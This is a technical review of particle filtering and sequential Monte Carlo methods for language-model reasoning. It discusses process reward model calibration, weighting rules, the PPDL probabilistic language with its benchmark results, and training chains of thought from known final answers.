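The problem with masking carries over to chained calls. Suppose a program queries the model for the birthplace of D2, and the model would reply "unknown" with probability 0.95. If masking allows only place names, every trace with D2 produces one, and D2 keeps its full influence on the root answer. The weight correction would multiply the weights of these traces by 0.05. That is sensible if "unknown" suggests that D2 is not a real director, but not if D2 is merely obscure. The programmer has to decide what "unknown" is evidence of, which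 isn't necessary with a five-letter limit.

Many of the potentials in this research are exact rules. A program can check with certainty whether a word has more than five letters or whether a column belongs to a table. It usually can't check with certainty whether a director's name is correct, so the potential has to rely on a search result or a model's judgement. If the potential favours the wrong director, adding particles only brings the program closer to the wrong distribution.

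Scoring traces as they grow also makes it easy to count the same evidence more than once. Suppose a judge reads the whole trace after each of three steps and gives 0.8 every time to one trace and 0.3 to another. Multiplying the three scores favours the first trace by a factor of 19. Dividing each score by the previous one before multiplying, as in the weighting step above, reduces the factor to 2.7.

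A grammatical error is also visible as soon as it occurs, but a wrong sub-answer may look plausible until the end of the chain, and a correct one may look odd at first. A useful potential for reasoning has to predict whether an unfinished trace will end in a correct answer, so researchers working on mathematics problems train models to supply the scores.

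## Particle filtering over reasoning steps

A process reward model is a language model trained to score unfinished reasoning, usually with a number between 0 and 1. Developers train it on partial solutions labeled by people or other models, or labeled with the fraction of sampled continuations that reached the right answer. *A Probabilistic Inference Approach to Inference-Time Scaling of LLMs* (Puri, Sudalairaj and colleagues, 2025) used such scores as factors in a particle filter that moves through a mathematical solution one step at a time.

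### Reasoning steps as hidden states

They describe a solution with a state-space model, in which a sequence of hidden states produces a sequence of observations. The hidden states are the reasoning steps x₁ to x_T. The language model supplies the probability of each step, given the question c and the steps before it. Each step has an observation o_t, which is 1 if the step is acceptable and 0 if it is not, and the process reward model supplies the probability r̂ that it is 1. The target is the distribution over solutions, given that every step is acceptable:

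p(x₁…x_T | c, o₁ = … = o_T = 1) ∝ Π_t p(x_t | c, x₁…x_{t−1}) × r̂(x_t)

This is essentially Dohan and colleagues' verifier formula, with the root answer included in the last step, but Puri and colleagues also built a sampler for it.

Each round of the filter adds one reasoning step to every unfinished particle, and a marker in the text shows where the step ends. Finished particles stay in the pool, so later rounds can still copy or drop them. The run ends when every particle has finished.

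### The case for sampling over search

The more common way to use a process reward model is to search for the highest-scoring solution, for example by beam search. Puri and colleagues argue that this is risky with an imperfect scorer, since a solution may rank first only because the scorer overrated it. Sampling spreads the particles over many solutions with fairly good scores, so one scoring error does less damage.

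Suppose the model is equally likely to write any of 100 partial solutions. Ninety-nine are sound and score 0.6, and one contains a mistake but scores 0.95. A search that keeps the highest-scoring solution always picks the faulty one. Resampling in proportion to the scores picks it with probability 0.95 / (99 × 0.6 + 0.95), or about 1.6%.

This protection has limits. If half of the solutions share a mistake and score 0.9, while the sound ones score 0.6, then 60% of the resampled particles will contain the mistake. The program also has to choose one particle at the end. *Reject, Resample, Repeat* (Golowich, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes the typical choice as the particle with the highest score, which means the program is again searching for the highest score. In the first example, 64 resampled particles would include the faulty solution 64% of the time, and the program would then choose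 it.

Puri and colleagues also point out that expressing a distribution's variables differently can move its peak but doesn't affect samples. This is true of continuous quantities, but it matters little for text, because relabelling the possible solutions doesn't change their probabilities.

### Results of early 2025

The main experiments gave four small models a budget of 64 generated solutions per problem, with Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B as the scorer. One baseline, best-of-N, generates N solutions independently and returns the highest-scoring one. A weighted version adds up the scores of solutions that share an answer. The strongest baseline, DVTS, runs several separate beam searches so that they don't all follow the same opening. The table gives the percentage of problems solved.

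| Model | MATH-500, one answer | MATH-500, weighted best-of-N | MATH-500, DVTS | MATH-500, particle filter | AIME 2024, DVTS | AIME 2024, particle filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 26.8 | 47.8 | 52.8 | 59.6 | 6.6 | 10.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 49.9 | 59.0 | 65.7 | 74.4 | 13.3 | 16.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 70.0 | 82.8 | 83.4 | 85.4 | 16.6 | 23.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 79.6 | 84.6 | 85.4 | 87.0 | 20.0 | 23.3 |

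On MATH-500, the particle filter led DVTS by 7 to 9 points with the general-purpose Llama models but by at most 2 points with the models specialised in mathematics. On AIME 2024, which has 30 problems, the particle filter led by one or two problems. Its best MATH-500 score equalled that of OpenAI's o1-preview, but o1-preview was well ahead on AIME at 40.0%.

DVTS needed 32 generated solutions to match the particle filter's result with 8 on the smallest model, and 128 to match it on Llama-3.1-8B. These counts leave out the compute used for scoring. Best-of-N needs the scorer only for finished solutions, while the particle filter runs it after every step, and the scorer is about seven times the size of the smallest generator. Puri and colleagues acknowledge the delay this causes. Their baselines do not include plain voting, which needs no scorer.

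On 100 problems with the smallest model, several separate groups of 16 particles did better overall than one large group with the same total budget. Particle Gibbs, which repeats the filter and carries one solution over from the previous run, had no clear advantage at the same budget. With Qwen2.5-Math-7B, it solved 87.2% of MATH-500, one problem more than the ordinary filter.

### From scores to resampling weights

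The paper gives two rules for turning scores into weights, and they disagree. In the text, each step multiplies a particle's weight by its score, as the posterior requires:

w_t ∝ w_{t−1} × r̂(x_t)

In the algorithm, the program resamples after every step and picks particle i with a probability given by a softmax:

exp(r̂_i) / Σ_j exp(r̂_j)

For two particles with scores of 0.9 and 0.1, the first rule gives odds of 9 to 1, while the softmax gives e^0.8, or about 2.2 to 1. Because the scores lie between 0 and 1, the softmax odds cannot exceed about 2.7 to 1, so even a step with a score of 0 has a fair chance of surviving. If the same two scores recur for five steps, the odds grow to 59,049 to 1 under the first rule and to about 55 to 1 under the softmax.

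A filter that follows the softmax rule therefore samples from roughly this distribution:

p(x₁…x_T | c) × exp(Σ_t r̂(x₁…x_t)), rescaled to add up to 1

A solution's support grows with the sum of its scores, so one terrible step reduces it only a little. This is a legitimate target, but it differs from the probability of a solution given that every step is acceptable. The formula is only approximate because the program keeps scoring finished solutions until the last particle ends, which counts their final scores several times.

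Another decision is what text to score. Puri and colleagues compared four methods on 100 problems, and giving the scorer the whole partial solution and taking a single score worked best. Multiplying such scores counts the early evidence repeatedly, as with the judge that reads the whole trace after each step. Golowich and colleagues treat the score as an estimate of the chance that the solution will end correctly, and they avoid the repeated counting by dividing each score by the previous one.

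Suppose solution A scores 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9 after its three steps, solution B scores 0.8, 0.6 and 0.3, and the model is equally likely to write either.

| Rule | Weight of A | Weight of B | Share of A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiply the scores | 0.315 | 0.144 | 0.69 |
| Multiply the exponentials of the scores | 8.17 | 5.47 | 0.60 |
| Divide each score by the previous one, then multiply | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.75 |

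All three rules favour A, so a program that only returns one solution may do equally well with any of them. But if it reports A's share as a probability, the choice of rule has to be based on what the scores mean.

Software can also transform the scores before applying the softmax. For scores of 0.9 and 0.1, taking logarithms restores the odds of 9 to 1, while taking log-odds, log(r̂ / (1 − r̂)), makes the odds 81 to 1.

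### Collapse onto a few particles

Repeated resampling removes alternatives even when every particle has the same score. If a program resamples eight equally weighted particles at random after each step, it takes about 14 rounds on average until all eight descend from a single earlier particle. They then share the same opening, so any sub-answer in that opening has a vote share of 1, however doubtful it was. Unequal scores make the particles converge on a single ancestor sooner.

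*Mitigating Premature Exploitation in Particle-based Monte Carlo for Inference-Time Scaling* (Giannone, Xu and colleagues, 2025) attributes premature exploitation to overconfident early scores. For 1,000-token partial solutions to 128 MATH-500 problems, the scores were consistently higher than the chances of success estimated by sampling continuations. On AIME 2025, runs with a larger effective sample size, meaning more even weights, solved more problems.

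Particles that all score about 0.95 have nearly equal weights, so optimistic scores alone would not cause a collapse. The effect depends on how the program converts scores into weights. Giannone and colleagues define the score as an approximate probability but then treat it as a log-likelihood and apply the plain softmax. With scores between 0 and 1, the effective sample size then cannot fall below 79% of the number of particles. Their remedy starts only when it falls to 50%, so their software presumably uses a sharper conversion. If it used log-odds, for instance, scores of 0.99 and 0.9 would give weights in a ratio of 11 to 1, and overconfidence near the top of the scale would concentrate the weights.

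The remedy, entropic particle filtering, divides the scores by a temperature before the softmax:

temperature = (N / effective sample size) × (1 − t/T)

Here t is the current step and T is the maximum number of steps. If eight particles have an effective sample size of 2 at the start of a run, the temperature is 4, which reduces odds of 9 to 1 to the fourth root of 9, or about 1.7 to 1. A quarter of the way through, with the same effective sample size, the temperature is 3 and the odds are about 2.1 to 1. The researchers use this rule only in the first half of a run, so that later scores, which are based on more reasoning, keep their full influence.

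Flattening the weights preserves alternatives but changes the target distribution. To keep the original posterior, the program would have to carry forward a weight on each particle that corrects for the flattening.

Look-ahead modulation, an optional addition, samples one more step for each particle, scores it, and multiplies the particle's weight by that score. The program then discards the extra step and resamples. The table gives the percentage of AIME problems solved, averaged over budgets from 2 to 32 particles and over five runs. The models answered without their separate thinking mode.

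| Model and test | Best-of-N | Particle filter | Entropic filter | Entropic filter with look-ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B, AIME 2024 | 6.0 | 12.2 | 11.4 | 13.5 |
| Qwen3-0.6B, AIME 2025 | 15.8 | 16.4 | 18.4 | 19.6 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, AIME 2024 | 18.8 | 20.4 | 25.0 | 25.6 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, AIME 2025 | 18.4 | 18.6 | 20.8 | 23.0 |

Each look-ahead requires generating an extra step for every particle. Even so, on AIME 2024 the version with look-ahead matched the version without it while using a quarter to a half as many particles.

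On 128 MATH-500 problems, Qwen2.5-1.5B solved 53.9% with plain voting, 60.2% with the ordinary filter and 66.4% with the entropic filter. With the seven-billion-parameter version, the entropic filter solved one more problem than the ordinary one. The benefit was largest when solutions could be long. With a limit of about 4,000 tokens, Qwen3-1.7B solved 20.0% of AIME 2025 with the ordinary filter and 18.9% with the entropic one. Raising the limit to 12,000 tokens increased these scores to 26.6% and 38.9%.

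Giannone and colleagues describe the entropic filter's advantage as greatest at small budgets, but their figures only partly support this. On AIME 2024, Qwen2.5-7B scored 18.1% with the ordinary filter and 16.1% with the entropic one in an average that gives small budgets more weight. The two filters were almost level in an average that favours large budgets.

### How wrong the step scores are

In *Distributional Process Reward Models*, Ma, Hadfield-Menell and Greenewald (2026) measured the calibration of the scorer that Puri and Giannone used in their main experiments. They compared its scores for partial solutions with the fraction of sampled continuations that reached the correct answer. The expected calibration error, mostly from overestimation, was between 0.17 and 0.44 on MATH-500 and between 0.56 and 0.77 on AIME problems from 2024 and 2025, depending on which of six models wrote the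 solutions.

To correct the scores, they trained a small network that maps the scorer's internal state to a distribution over the chance of success. The distribution can distinguish a partial solution whose prospects are clearly middling from one that gets a middling estimate because the scorer gives little indication either way. The correction lowered the calibration error to between 0.03 and 0.24 on MATH-500 and between 0.09 and 0.42 on AIME. AIME is the fairer test because the MATH-500 figures include problems from the training data, and most of the corrected scores on AIME were still far from reliable.

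Calibration matters directly if a program uses a score to decide how many solutions to generate. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the number needed for a chance C of at least one success is

N = log(1 − C) / log(1 − p), rounded up

With an estimate of p = 0.9, the program needs two attempts for a 99% chance of at least one success. If the true value is 0.2, it needs 21. In experiments with this rule, the uncorrected scores gave nearly the same budget at every setting of C, while the corrected scores gave a wider range of budgets, and accuracy rose as the budget increased.

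A particle filter that follows the posterior is less sensitive to miscalibration, because a scorer that triples every chance of success leaves the ratios between the weights unchanged. But a scorer that gives 0.9 and 0.7 to solutions whose true chances are 0.3 and 0.03 reduces the ratio between them from 10 to about 1.3. The calibration error doesn't show which of these mistakes a scorer makes. Ma and colleagues tested their correction only with best-of-N, so its effect on particle filtering is unknown.

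### Rewriting duplicated solutions

Better resampling can delay a collapse but can't create new alternatives after one. *Sampling for Quality* adds a repair step, which statisticians call rejuvenation. After resampling, the program finds duplicated particles with low scores and proposes a new version of each one's last block of text. It samples two continuations of each version, old and new, to estimate future rewards, then accepts or rejects the proposal with the Metropolis-Hastings rule described earlier for power sampling.

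The experiments used 16 particles and, for mathematics, blocks of 512 tokens. The table compares reward-guided SMC with and without the additions.

| Model and test | SMC alone | SMC with rejuvenation and look-ahead | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, MATH-500 | 71.0 | 79.0 | 74.0 |
| DeepSeek-Math-7B, MATH-500 | 51.6 | 60.4 | 49.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, GPQA Diamond | 32.3 | 38.4 | 35.4 |
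| Qwen2.5-7B, HumanEval | 78.7 | 87.8 | 56.1 |

(The paper's abstract gives 78.4% instead of 79.0% for the first row.) The researchers added rejuvenation and look-ahead together, so we can't tell how much each contributed to the gains. On HumanEval, the rewards came partly from running unit tests. If those tests overlap with the ones that grade the final program, the sampler is using some of the grading tests to choose its answer, and comparisons with methods that use no tests are unfair.

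The final particles also have no single clear target distribution. The SMC weights target a low-temperature version of the model, which sharpens each token's distribution separately, while the acceptance rule targets a sharpened distribution over whole transcripts. The program applies that rule only to low-scoring duplicates. The share of surviving particles that give an answer therefore doesn't estimate its probability under either distribution, though the method may be a good way to find high-scoring solutions.

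### How many particles a guarantee requires

Golowich and colleagues proved that SMC with an imperfect scorer produces samples close to the target distribution if two conditions hold. The target is the language model's own distribution over solutions, restricted to the correct ones. V* is the true probability that the model will complete a partial solution correctly, and V̂ is the scorer's estimate of it.

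The first limits how much can depend on one step by requiring that no step raise V* by more than a factor of C_act. Suppose a problem requires a trick that the model finds one time in 50, after which success is certain. Finding the trick raises V* from 0.02 to 1, so C_act is at least 50. A large C_act is a problem even with a perfect scorer, because the scorer can't select a good particle if none finds the trick, which happens 52% of the time with 32 particles.

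The second condition limits the scorer's errors. At each step, one compares two distributions over partial solutions, one weighted by V* and the other by V̂. The measure is the chi-squared divergence, which is 0 when they are identical and must not exceed C_χ². It equals

average of (V̂ / V*) × average of (V* / V̂) − 1

where both averages are over partial solutions drawn from the target. For a scorer that triples every chance of success, this is 3 × 1/3 − 1 = 0, which confirms that a constant exaggeration does no harm. For a scorer that doubles half of the values and halves the rest, it is 1.25 × 1.25 − 1, or about 0.56.

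If both conditions hold for a solution of H steps, the error with N particles is at most

√(H² × C_act × (C_χ² + 1) / N)

The error is the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions assign to any event. With H = 10, C_act = 2 and C_χ² = 1, the bound is √(400/N), so it takes 40,000 particles to guarantee an error of at most 0.1. Doubling the number of steps quadruples the number of particles. With 32 particles the bound is 3.5, which guarantees nothing because the distance never exceeds 1. The bound is only a sufficient condition, so fewer particles may be enough in practice.

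The guarantee also covers only the average over many runs. Suppose the correct probabilities of two sub-answers are 0.7 and 0.3. A filter that collapses onto the first in 70% of runs and onto the second in 30% has no error by this measure, even though every run gives one sub-answer a share of 1. Someone who runs the filter once and reads off the shares needs a stronger guarantee.

Even with a perfect scorer and C_act = 2, the number of particles ordinary SMC needs grows at least in proportion to √H in the worst case, where H is the length. This is because each particle's survival depends on which others happen to be present. Golowich and colleagues propose a variant that accepts or rejects each new step independently of the other particles, with a probability proportional to V̂ after the step divided by V̂ before it. With a perfect scorer, this variant is exact with a single particle.

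With an imperfect scorer, they prove a limit for every method without lookahead, meaning any method that chooses which particles to keep without scores from later steps. Even if C_act is 2 and V̂ is always within a factor of e³, or about 20, of V*, such a method cannot guarantee an error below 1/3 for long solutions if it uses at most

log H / (4 log log H)

particles. This number grows extremely slowly and is still below 2 for a million steps, so it places no practical limit on current programs. Its interest is theoretical, since it proves that no fixed number of particles works for every length. The gap between this limit and the number that the guarantee requires is still open.

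### When a worse approximation gives better answers

The theory held up well in an artificial task with a known target. Golowich and colleagues had Qwen3-0.6B write stories from one prompt and used SMC to imitate the stories it would write from another. In one set of 50 cases, where they varied only the accuracy of the scores, the scores' divergence from the correct values correlated with the sampling error at 0.81.

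For mathematics, they ran SMC and best-of-N 100 times each on every MATH-500 problem, with 32 particles or samples and the same scorer that Puri and colleagues used. SMC was at least as accurate as best-of-N on the vast majority of problems, and results on AIME were similar. This is stronger evidence than a higher average, because SMC could have a higher average and still do worse on many problems.

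They then varied how sharply the scorer separates good partial solutions from bad ones, using ten MATH-500 problems. Sharper scores often increased the chi-squared divergence from the true target, but also often raised accuracy. They measured the accuracy of a random surviving particle, so choosing the top scorer at the end can't explain the gain. By contrast, Loula and colleagues had found that a closer approximation usually went with better outputs on most of their tasks.

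Golowich and colleagues suspect that sharper scores remove more wrong solutions but also some correct ones. Suppose a problem has three correct methods, which make up 50%, 30% and 20% of the model's correct solutions. A sampler that always uses the first method has a distance of 0.5 from the target, even though it is always right. Because the target in this experiment contains only correct solutions, the divergence measures how well the sampler covers the different correct methods, not whether the root answers have the right probabilities.

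When the root answer is uncertain, sharpening the scores, like sharpening the answers, can make a randomly chosen particle right more often but make the shares too extreme to report as probabilities. In the director example, raising the checker's scores to the fourth power increases France's share from 0.627 to 0.878, although the program has no new evidence for France.

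## PPDL, a probabilistic language for flows of model calls

Most programs that sample many traces mix the code that solves the problem with the code that manages the particles, so a developer who wants to replace voting with a particle filter has to rewrite the program. PPDL, which Mandel and colleagues presented at ICML 2026, separates the two. The developer describes a single run of the flow, such as writing a plan and then writing code that follows it, and chooses the inference method with a setting. The language extends PDL, an earlier IBM language for writing prompts, and its programs can also loop, branch, run Python code and call outside tools.

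### Samples, factors and engines

A PPDL program is a list of blocks. A text block adds a message to the context. A model block sends the whole context to a language model and samples a reply. A factor block adds a number to the score of the trace, which starts at 0. Scores are logarithms, so adding them multiplies the weights, and a factor of −∞ eliminates the trace. If trace i returns the value vᵢ with score sᵢ, the probability of a value v is its share of the total weight:

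Pr(v) = Σ_{i: vᵢ = v} exp(sᵢ) / Σ_i exp(sᵢ)

The developer can run the same program with any of three engines. Majority voting ignores the scores, importance sampling applies the formula to complete traces, and SMC resamples at every factor and then resets the scores to 0.

To show the work this saves, Mandel and colleagues also wrote one of their flows in ordinary Python. For importance sampling, they had to put a loop around the whole flow. For SMC, they had to split that loop in two and resample between the halves, and a flow with more factors would need more splits.

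The PPDL paper calls PPDL the first probabilistic programming language for flows of model calls, but doesn't mention the earlier cascades library. Dohan and colleagues built that library in 2022 as a probabilistic language inside Python, with recursion, verifiers and tool calls, and PyPI's *Cascades* page still offers the code for download. PPDL adds a formal account of how such a language behaves and a comparison of several engines on the same flows, whereas Dohan and colleagues tested only rejection sampling.

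### A judge's opinion as a factor

The paper's main example asks for a Python function that computes the nth centered hexagonal number. These numbers count the dots in a hexagon built up in rings around a central dot: 1, 7, 19 and so on. The correct formula is 1 + 3n(n − 1), and the problem statement includes the test that the tenth number is 271. The program has five steps:

1. Llama 4 Maverick, a language model from Meta, writes a plan in English.
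2. The same model judges whether the plan is correct, and the program uses its verdict as a factor.
3. The model writes a function that follows the plan.
4. A linter, which checks code for errors and poor style without running it, supplies a second factor.
5. The program returns the function.

The plan is the sub-answer here and the function is the root answer. For the first factor, the program looks up the probabilities p_t and p_f that the judge assigns to the replies "true" and "false", and computes

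score = log( p_t / (p_t + p_f) )

If the judge gives "true" a probability of 0.6 and "false" 0.2, with the rest spread over other words, the weight of the trace is 0.6/0.8, or 0.75. Unlike a plain verdict, this weight distinguishes a doubtful yes from a confident one.

With five particles and importance sampling, the program returned this distribution:

| Formula in the function | Particles | Probability |
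|---|---|---|
| 1 + 3n(n + 1) | 3 | 0.00005 |
| 1 + 3n(n − 1) | 1 | 0.99988 |
| 1 + 6n(n + 1)/2 | 1 | 0.00007 |

Only the second is right. Voting would have returned the first, which has three of the five votes. The third is the first formula written differently, so four of the five particles made the same mistake.

The judge's scores alone appear to have determined the result. In a similar run that the paper sets out step by step, the linter gave all five functions the same score, −0.69, which cancels out of the formula. The judge's scores were almost 0 for the two correct traces and between −14 and −17 for the three wrong ones, meaning that it gave "true" less than a millionth of the probability of "false" for each of the wrong plans.

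The program didn't need a judge in this case. Both wrong formulas give 331 for the tenth number, so running the test in the problem statement would have rejected them with certainty. PPDL allows a test like this as a hard factor, but many questions don't include one.

### What a probability of 0.99988 means

Only one of the five particles had the correct function, so counting alone would give that function a probability of 0.2. The reported probability was 0.99988 because the correct particle weighed about 33,000 times as much as the average of the other four. If each wrong particle had weighed a hundredth as much as the correct one, the probability would have been 0.96, and if each had weighed a tenth as much, it would have been 0.71. The program would have chosen the same function with any of these weights, so its choice is far less sensitive to the judge's exact numbers than its stated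 confidence is.

The formula also gives each trace a probability relative only to the other traces in the run. In the paper's two runs with importance sampling, three of the ten traces were correct. At that rate, about 17% of runs with five particles would contain no correct function. Suppose a run had produced only the three wrong traces from the step-by-step example. The judge rejected all three, but dividing by the total weight would still make their probabilities add up to 1. Since they all compute the same wrong values, that function would appear certain. The problem would be visible in the average weight before the division, which would be below one in a million. It was about 0.2 in the actual run, where two of the five traces were correct and the linter's score halved every weight. A program that reports confidence should therefore report this average too.

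Several of the paper's programs give a trace a score of −100 if it fails with an error. If all five traces failed this way and returned nothing, the formula would give the empty answer a probability of 1.

The reported probability also depends on how solutions are grouped. When Mandel and colleagues ran the hexagonal number program with SMC, the judge approved two of the five plans, and resampling replaced the other three with copies of those two. All five particles then produced correct functions. The paper lists them as five solutions with a probability of 0.2 each, although this run gave better grounds for confidence than the one that reported 0.99988. The probabilities would reflect this only if functions that compute the same thing were grouped together, even when their text differs.

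Mandel and colleagues didn't test whether the judge's probabilities match how often the plans are correct. As future work, they suggest calibrating the factors so that several constraints in one program have suitable relative weights. There is reason to expect poor calibration, because the judge is the same model that wrote the plan and may share the misunderstanding that led to a mistake. Some models in the main experiments also reason before they reply, which may make either "true" or "false" nearly certain by the end of the reasoning. Damani and colleagues suspected the same of final answers.

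Even a perfectly calibrated judge would not make the final probabilities calibrated. Suppose a model writes plan A in 20% of traces and plan B in 80%, and exactly one of them is correct. A judge that has taken everything into account gives A a probability of 0.9 and B 0.1, and is right to do so. The program multiplies these numbers by how often the model writes each plan, so A gets

0.2 × 0.9 / (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1) = 0.69

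even though A is correct in 90% of such cases. Multiplying is right if the factor measures only new evidence. A probability of being correct already includes the judge's own view of which plans are plausible beforehand, so the program counts that part twice.

### Gains and losses on five benchmarks

The main experiments covered six models and five benchmarks, with up to 500 questions from each. Every engine ran five particles, and the researchers averaged the results over three runs. The flows differ in how many factors they contain and where these occur:

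- **GSM8K and MATH-500 (mathematics).** The model solves the problem, and the same model then judges the result. On GSM8K the judge sees only the final number, while on MATH-500 it reads the solution line by line.
- **MBPP and LiveCodeBench (programming).** The model writes a plan and then code. It judges both, and a linter checks the code.
- **FEVER (fact-checking).** The model searches Wikipedia and decides whether a claim is true. It judges whether each search topic is sensible and whether the evidence is sufficient.

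The table shows some of the largest gains and losses, in percent. The last column gives the share of questions for which at least one of the five traces was right, which is the highest accuracy possible by choosing among them.

| Benchmark and model | One run | Voting | Importance sampling | SMC | At least one right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, granite4-small | 83.8 | 90.4 | 93.7 | 92.3 | 96.1 |
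| MATH-500, granite4-micro | 47.4 | 47.7 | 52.5 | 51.1 | 66.5 |
| MBPP, granite4-small | 69.7 | 69.7 | 80.5 | 80.2 | 92.0 |
| MBPP, gpt-oss-20b | 92.3 | 93.1 | 91.7 | 92.4 | 98.0 |
| LiveCodeBench, gpt-oss-120b | 30.3 | 19.5 | 36.1 | 35.8 | 48.2 |
| LiveCodeBench, gpt-oss-20b | 20.8 | 12.5 | 8.0 | 15.9 | 40.2 |
| FEVER, llama4-maverick | 81.6 | 81.7 | 80.9 | 81.0 | 85.7 |

The result for granite4-small on MBPP is the best argument for factors. Voting added nothing, probably because two correct programs rarely have identical text. Importance sampling gained 10.8 points, nearly half of what a perfect choice among the traces would have gained. However, five traces of this flow take 20 model calls, half of them to the judge, while a single program generated without the judge takes two.

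Across the 30 combinations of model and benchmark, importance sampling beat a single run in at least 24 and did worse in at least four. It beat voting in at least 20 and did worse in at least nine. In their summary for general readers, Mandel and colleagues overstate these results by describing "consistent improvements" over both.

SMC did worse than importance sampling in at least 18 of the 30 combinations. It did worse in nine of the twelve cases on the two mathematics benchmarks because the flow's only factor comes after the model has answered. At that point there is no remaining work to redirect, so resampling only adds randomness to weights that importance sampling uses directly.

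FEVER is the benchmark most like the multi-hop questions in earlier examples, because its root answer depends on facts found along the way. No engine gained more than two points on FEVER with any model. This may be partly because the factors score the search topics and the amount of evidence but not the final verdict.

### The losses on LiveCodeBench

Mandel and colleagues do not explain the losses on LiveCodeBench, but the programs in their appendix suggest a cause. Both programming flows require the model to mark its code in a particular way so that the program can extract it from the reply. If extraction fails, the MBPP program uses the whole reply as the code, while the LiveCodeBench program returns an empty answer.

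Two failed extractions would outvote three different correct programs, because empty answers are all identical and working programs usually differ. If extraction failed in around 30% of traces on every problem, at least two of the five answers would be empty for about 47% of problems, and voting would lose about as much as it did with the two gpt-oss models. Voting hardly changed the results of the other four models, as expected if they marked their code correctly.

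This can't be the whole explanation for gpt-oss-20b, whose accuracy fell to 8.0% with importance sampling. If its factors had been pure noise, the program would in effect have picked traces at random and scored close to the 20.8% of a single run. It scored far lower, so the factors must have favoured traces that failed. A linter finds no errors in an empty program, so only the judge could have rejected one. The larger gpt-oss-120b gained almost six points with the same flow, which suggests that the smaller model was the worse judge, but the paper doesn't report the judges' scores.

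None of these experiments measured calibration. They report only accuracy and use the probabilities only to choose an answer. So although PPDL carries uncertainty through a flow, Mandel and colleagues have not shown that the final probabilities are reliable.

### Searching for proofs with a reliable checker

Another experiment took its factors from Rocq (formerly Coq), a proof assistant that checks mathematical proofs mechanically. The task was to prove 244 statements from the miniF2F benchmark, which range from simple school algebra to olympiad problems. The model, gpt-oss-120b, writes a proof and Rocq checks it. If the proof fails, the model receives the errors and tries again. A run ends as soon as any particle has a valid proof or the particles have together used a million tokens.

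With importance sampling, the particles are independent attempts, because the run stops at the first valid proof and never uses the weights. With SMC, the program uses the number of errors in each attempt as a factor, so it copies the attempts that seem closest to working. The table shows the number of statements proved, averaged over three runs.

| Particles | Importance sampling | SMC |
|---|---|---|
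| 1 | 72.7 | – |
| 5 | 82.7 | 84.7 |
| 10 | 84.3 | 91.3 |
| 20 | 87.0 | 94.3 |
| 40 | 87.7 | 95.0 |

Two-thirds of the improvement from 72.7 to 95.0 proofs came from dividing the same budget among independent attempts. A single particle could make up to 74 successive attempts at one proof, while 40 particles under SMC had time for only nine rounds. Even so, starting over often helped more than another repair. Resampling added another 7.3 proofs, about three times the standard deviation between runs. The effect is probably real, though there were only three runs.

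The program printed in the appendix subtracts 1 from the score for every failed attempt, however many errors it contains. Particles that failed in the same round would have equal weights, so resampling would choose between them at random. This would be unlikely to produce a steady advantage, so the experiments presumably used the error count that the main text describes.

This flow suits SMC much better than the mathematics flows do, because it has a factor after every attempt, when there is still work left to redirect. But it provides no evidence about whether PPDL's probabilities are reliable, because a proof that Rocq has accepted needs no probability.

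### Random variables inside one generated program

PPDL draws a new sample for every model call, which takes a lot of computation. Garg, Israel and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Programs of Thought*, get many samples from one call by treating parts of the generated text as random variables. The model answers a question by writing a short program. When it writes a digit or an operator such as "+", it also computes probabilities for the alternatives. Ordinary systems discard these probabilities, but this method uses them to draw variants of the program without calling the model again.

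In one problem, James is 10 and a year younger than Corey, and Amy is two years younger than Corey and five years older than Jackson. The model correctly computed Corey's age as 11 but added 2 instead of subtracting it to get Amy's age. A variant with a minus sign instead of the plus gave Jackson's correct age, 4.

The variants assume that the rest of the program does not depend on the symbols that change. Suppose a model would write only "2 + 3" or "3 + 2". If it wrote "2 + 3" and the method changed only the first digit, the result could be "3 + 3", which the model would never have written. The same error in the director example would replace D1 with D2 but keep D1's birthplace. Garg and colleagues prove that their samples converge to the model's own distribution if the assumption holds, and they acknowledge that the two distributions differ if it does not.

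They tested the method with Qwen2.5 models on GSM8K, CRUXEval and Plot2Code. The CRUXEval task is to find an input that makes a given function return a given output, and the Plot2Code task is to write code that reproduces a chart. The table gives scores in percent for the seven-billion-parameter models.

| Benchmark | One sample | One sample with 5 variants | Five samples | Five samples with 5 variants each |
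|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 82.71 | 84.76 | 91.20 | 93.02 |
| CRUXEval | 57.12 | 60.62 | 73.37 | 76.87 |
| Plot2Code | 36.70 | 42.48 | 69.92 | 71.95 |

A verifier picks the best candidate in each case, and on GSM8K the verifier has the correct answer. The GSM8K scores therefore show how often at least one candidate was right, like the last column of the PPDL results, and extra candidates can only raise them. A program answering a real question would have to choose a candidate without the correct answer. Plot2Code has the same limitation, because its verifier compares each candidate with the reference chart. The CRUXEval scores are achievable in practice, since anyone can run the function and see its output.

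Variants also help much less than real samples. On all three benchmarks, five samples did far better than one sample with five variants. From a curve fitted to the GSM8K results, Garg and colleagues estimate that adding 20 variants to each of 20 samples is equivalent to drawing about 39 more samples, or roughly one extra model call for every ten variants. Variants are still useful because drawing them takes almost no time.

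Like Mandel and colleagues, they did not measure calibration. Their variants would also be a poor basis for a vote share, because the method deliberately never resamples the model's original program.

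## Training the intermediate steps from known final answers

PPDL and the particle filters leave the language model unchanged and use extra computation for every new question. A developer with a collection of questions and their correct root answers can train the steps instead. Such collections rarely include the sub-answers, because writing out correct reasoning for thousands of questions is expensive. The training program therefore has to infer which sub-answers probably led to each known answer.

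### The objective and its gradient

Write a* for the known answer and θ for the model's trainable parameters. Phan, Hoffman and colleagues (2023), in *Training Chain-of-Thought via Latent-Variable Inference*, maximize the average over all questions of

log p(a* | q) = log Σ_z p(z | q) × p(a* | z, q)

where p(z | q) depends on θ. The gradient, written ∇, is the direction in which to change θ. Since the derivative of a logarithm is the derivative of its contents divided by the contents,

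∇ log p(a* | q) = Σ_z ∇p(z | q) × p(a* | z, q) / p(a* | q)

The same rule in reverse turns ∇p(z | q) into p(z | q) × ∇ log p(z | q). The factors in front of ∇ log p(z | q) are then p(z | q) × p(a* | z, q) / p(a* | q), which by Bayes' rule is the posterior probability of z given the known answer:

∇ log p(a* | q) = Σ_z p(z | q, a*) × ∇ log p(z | q)

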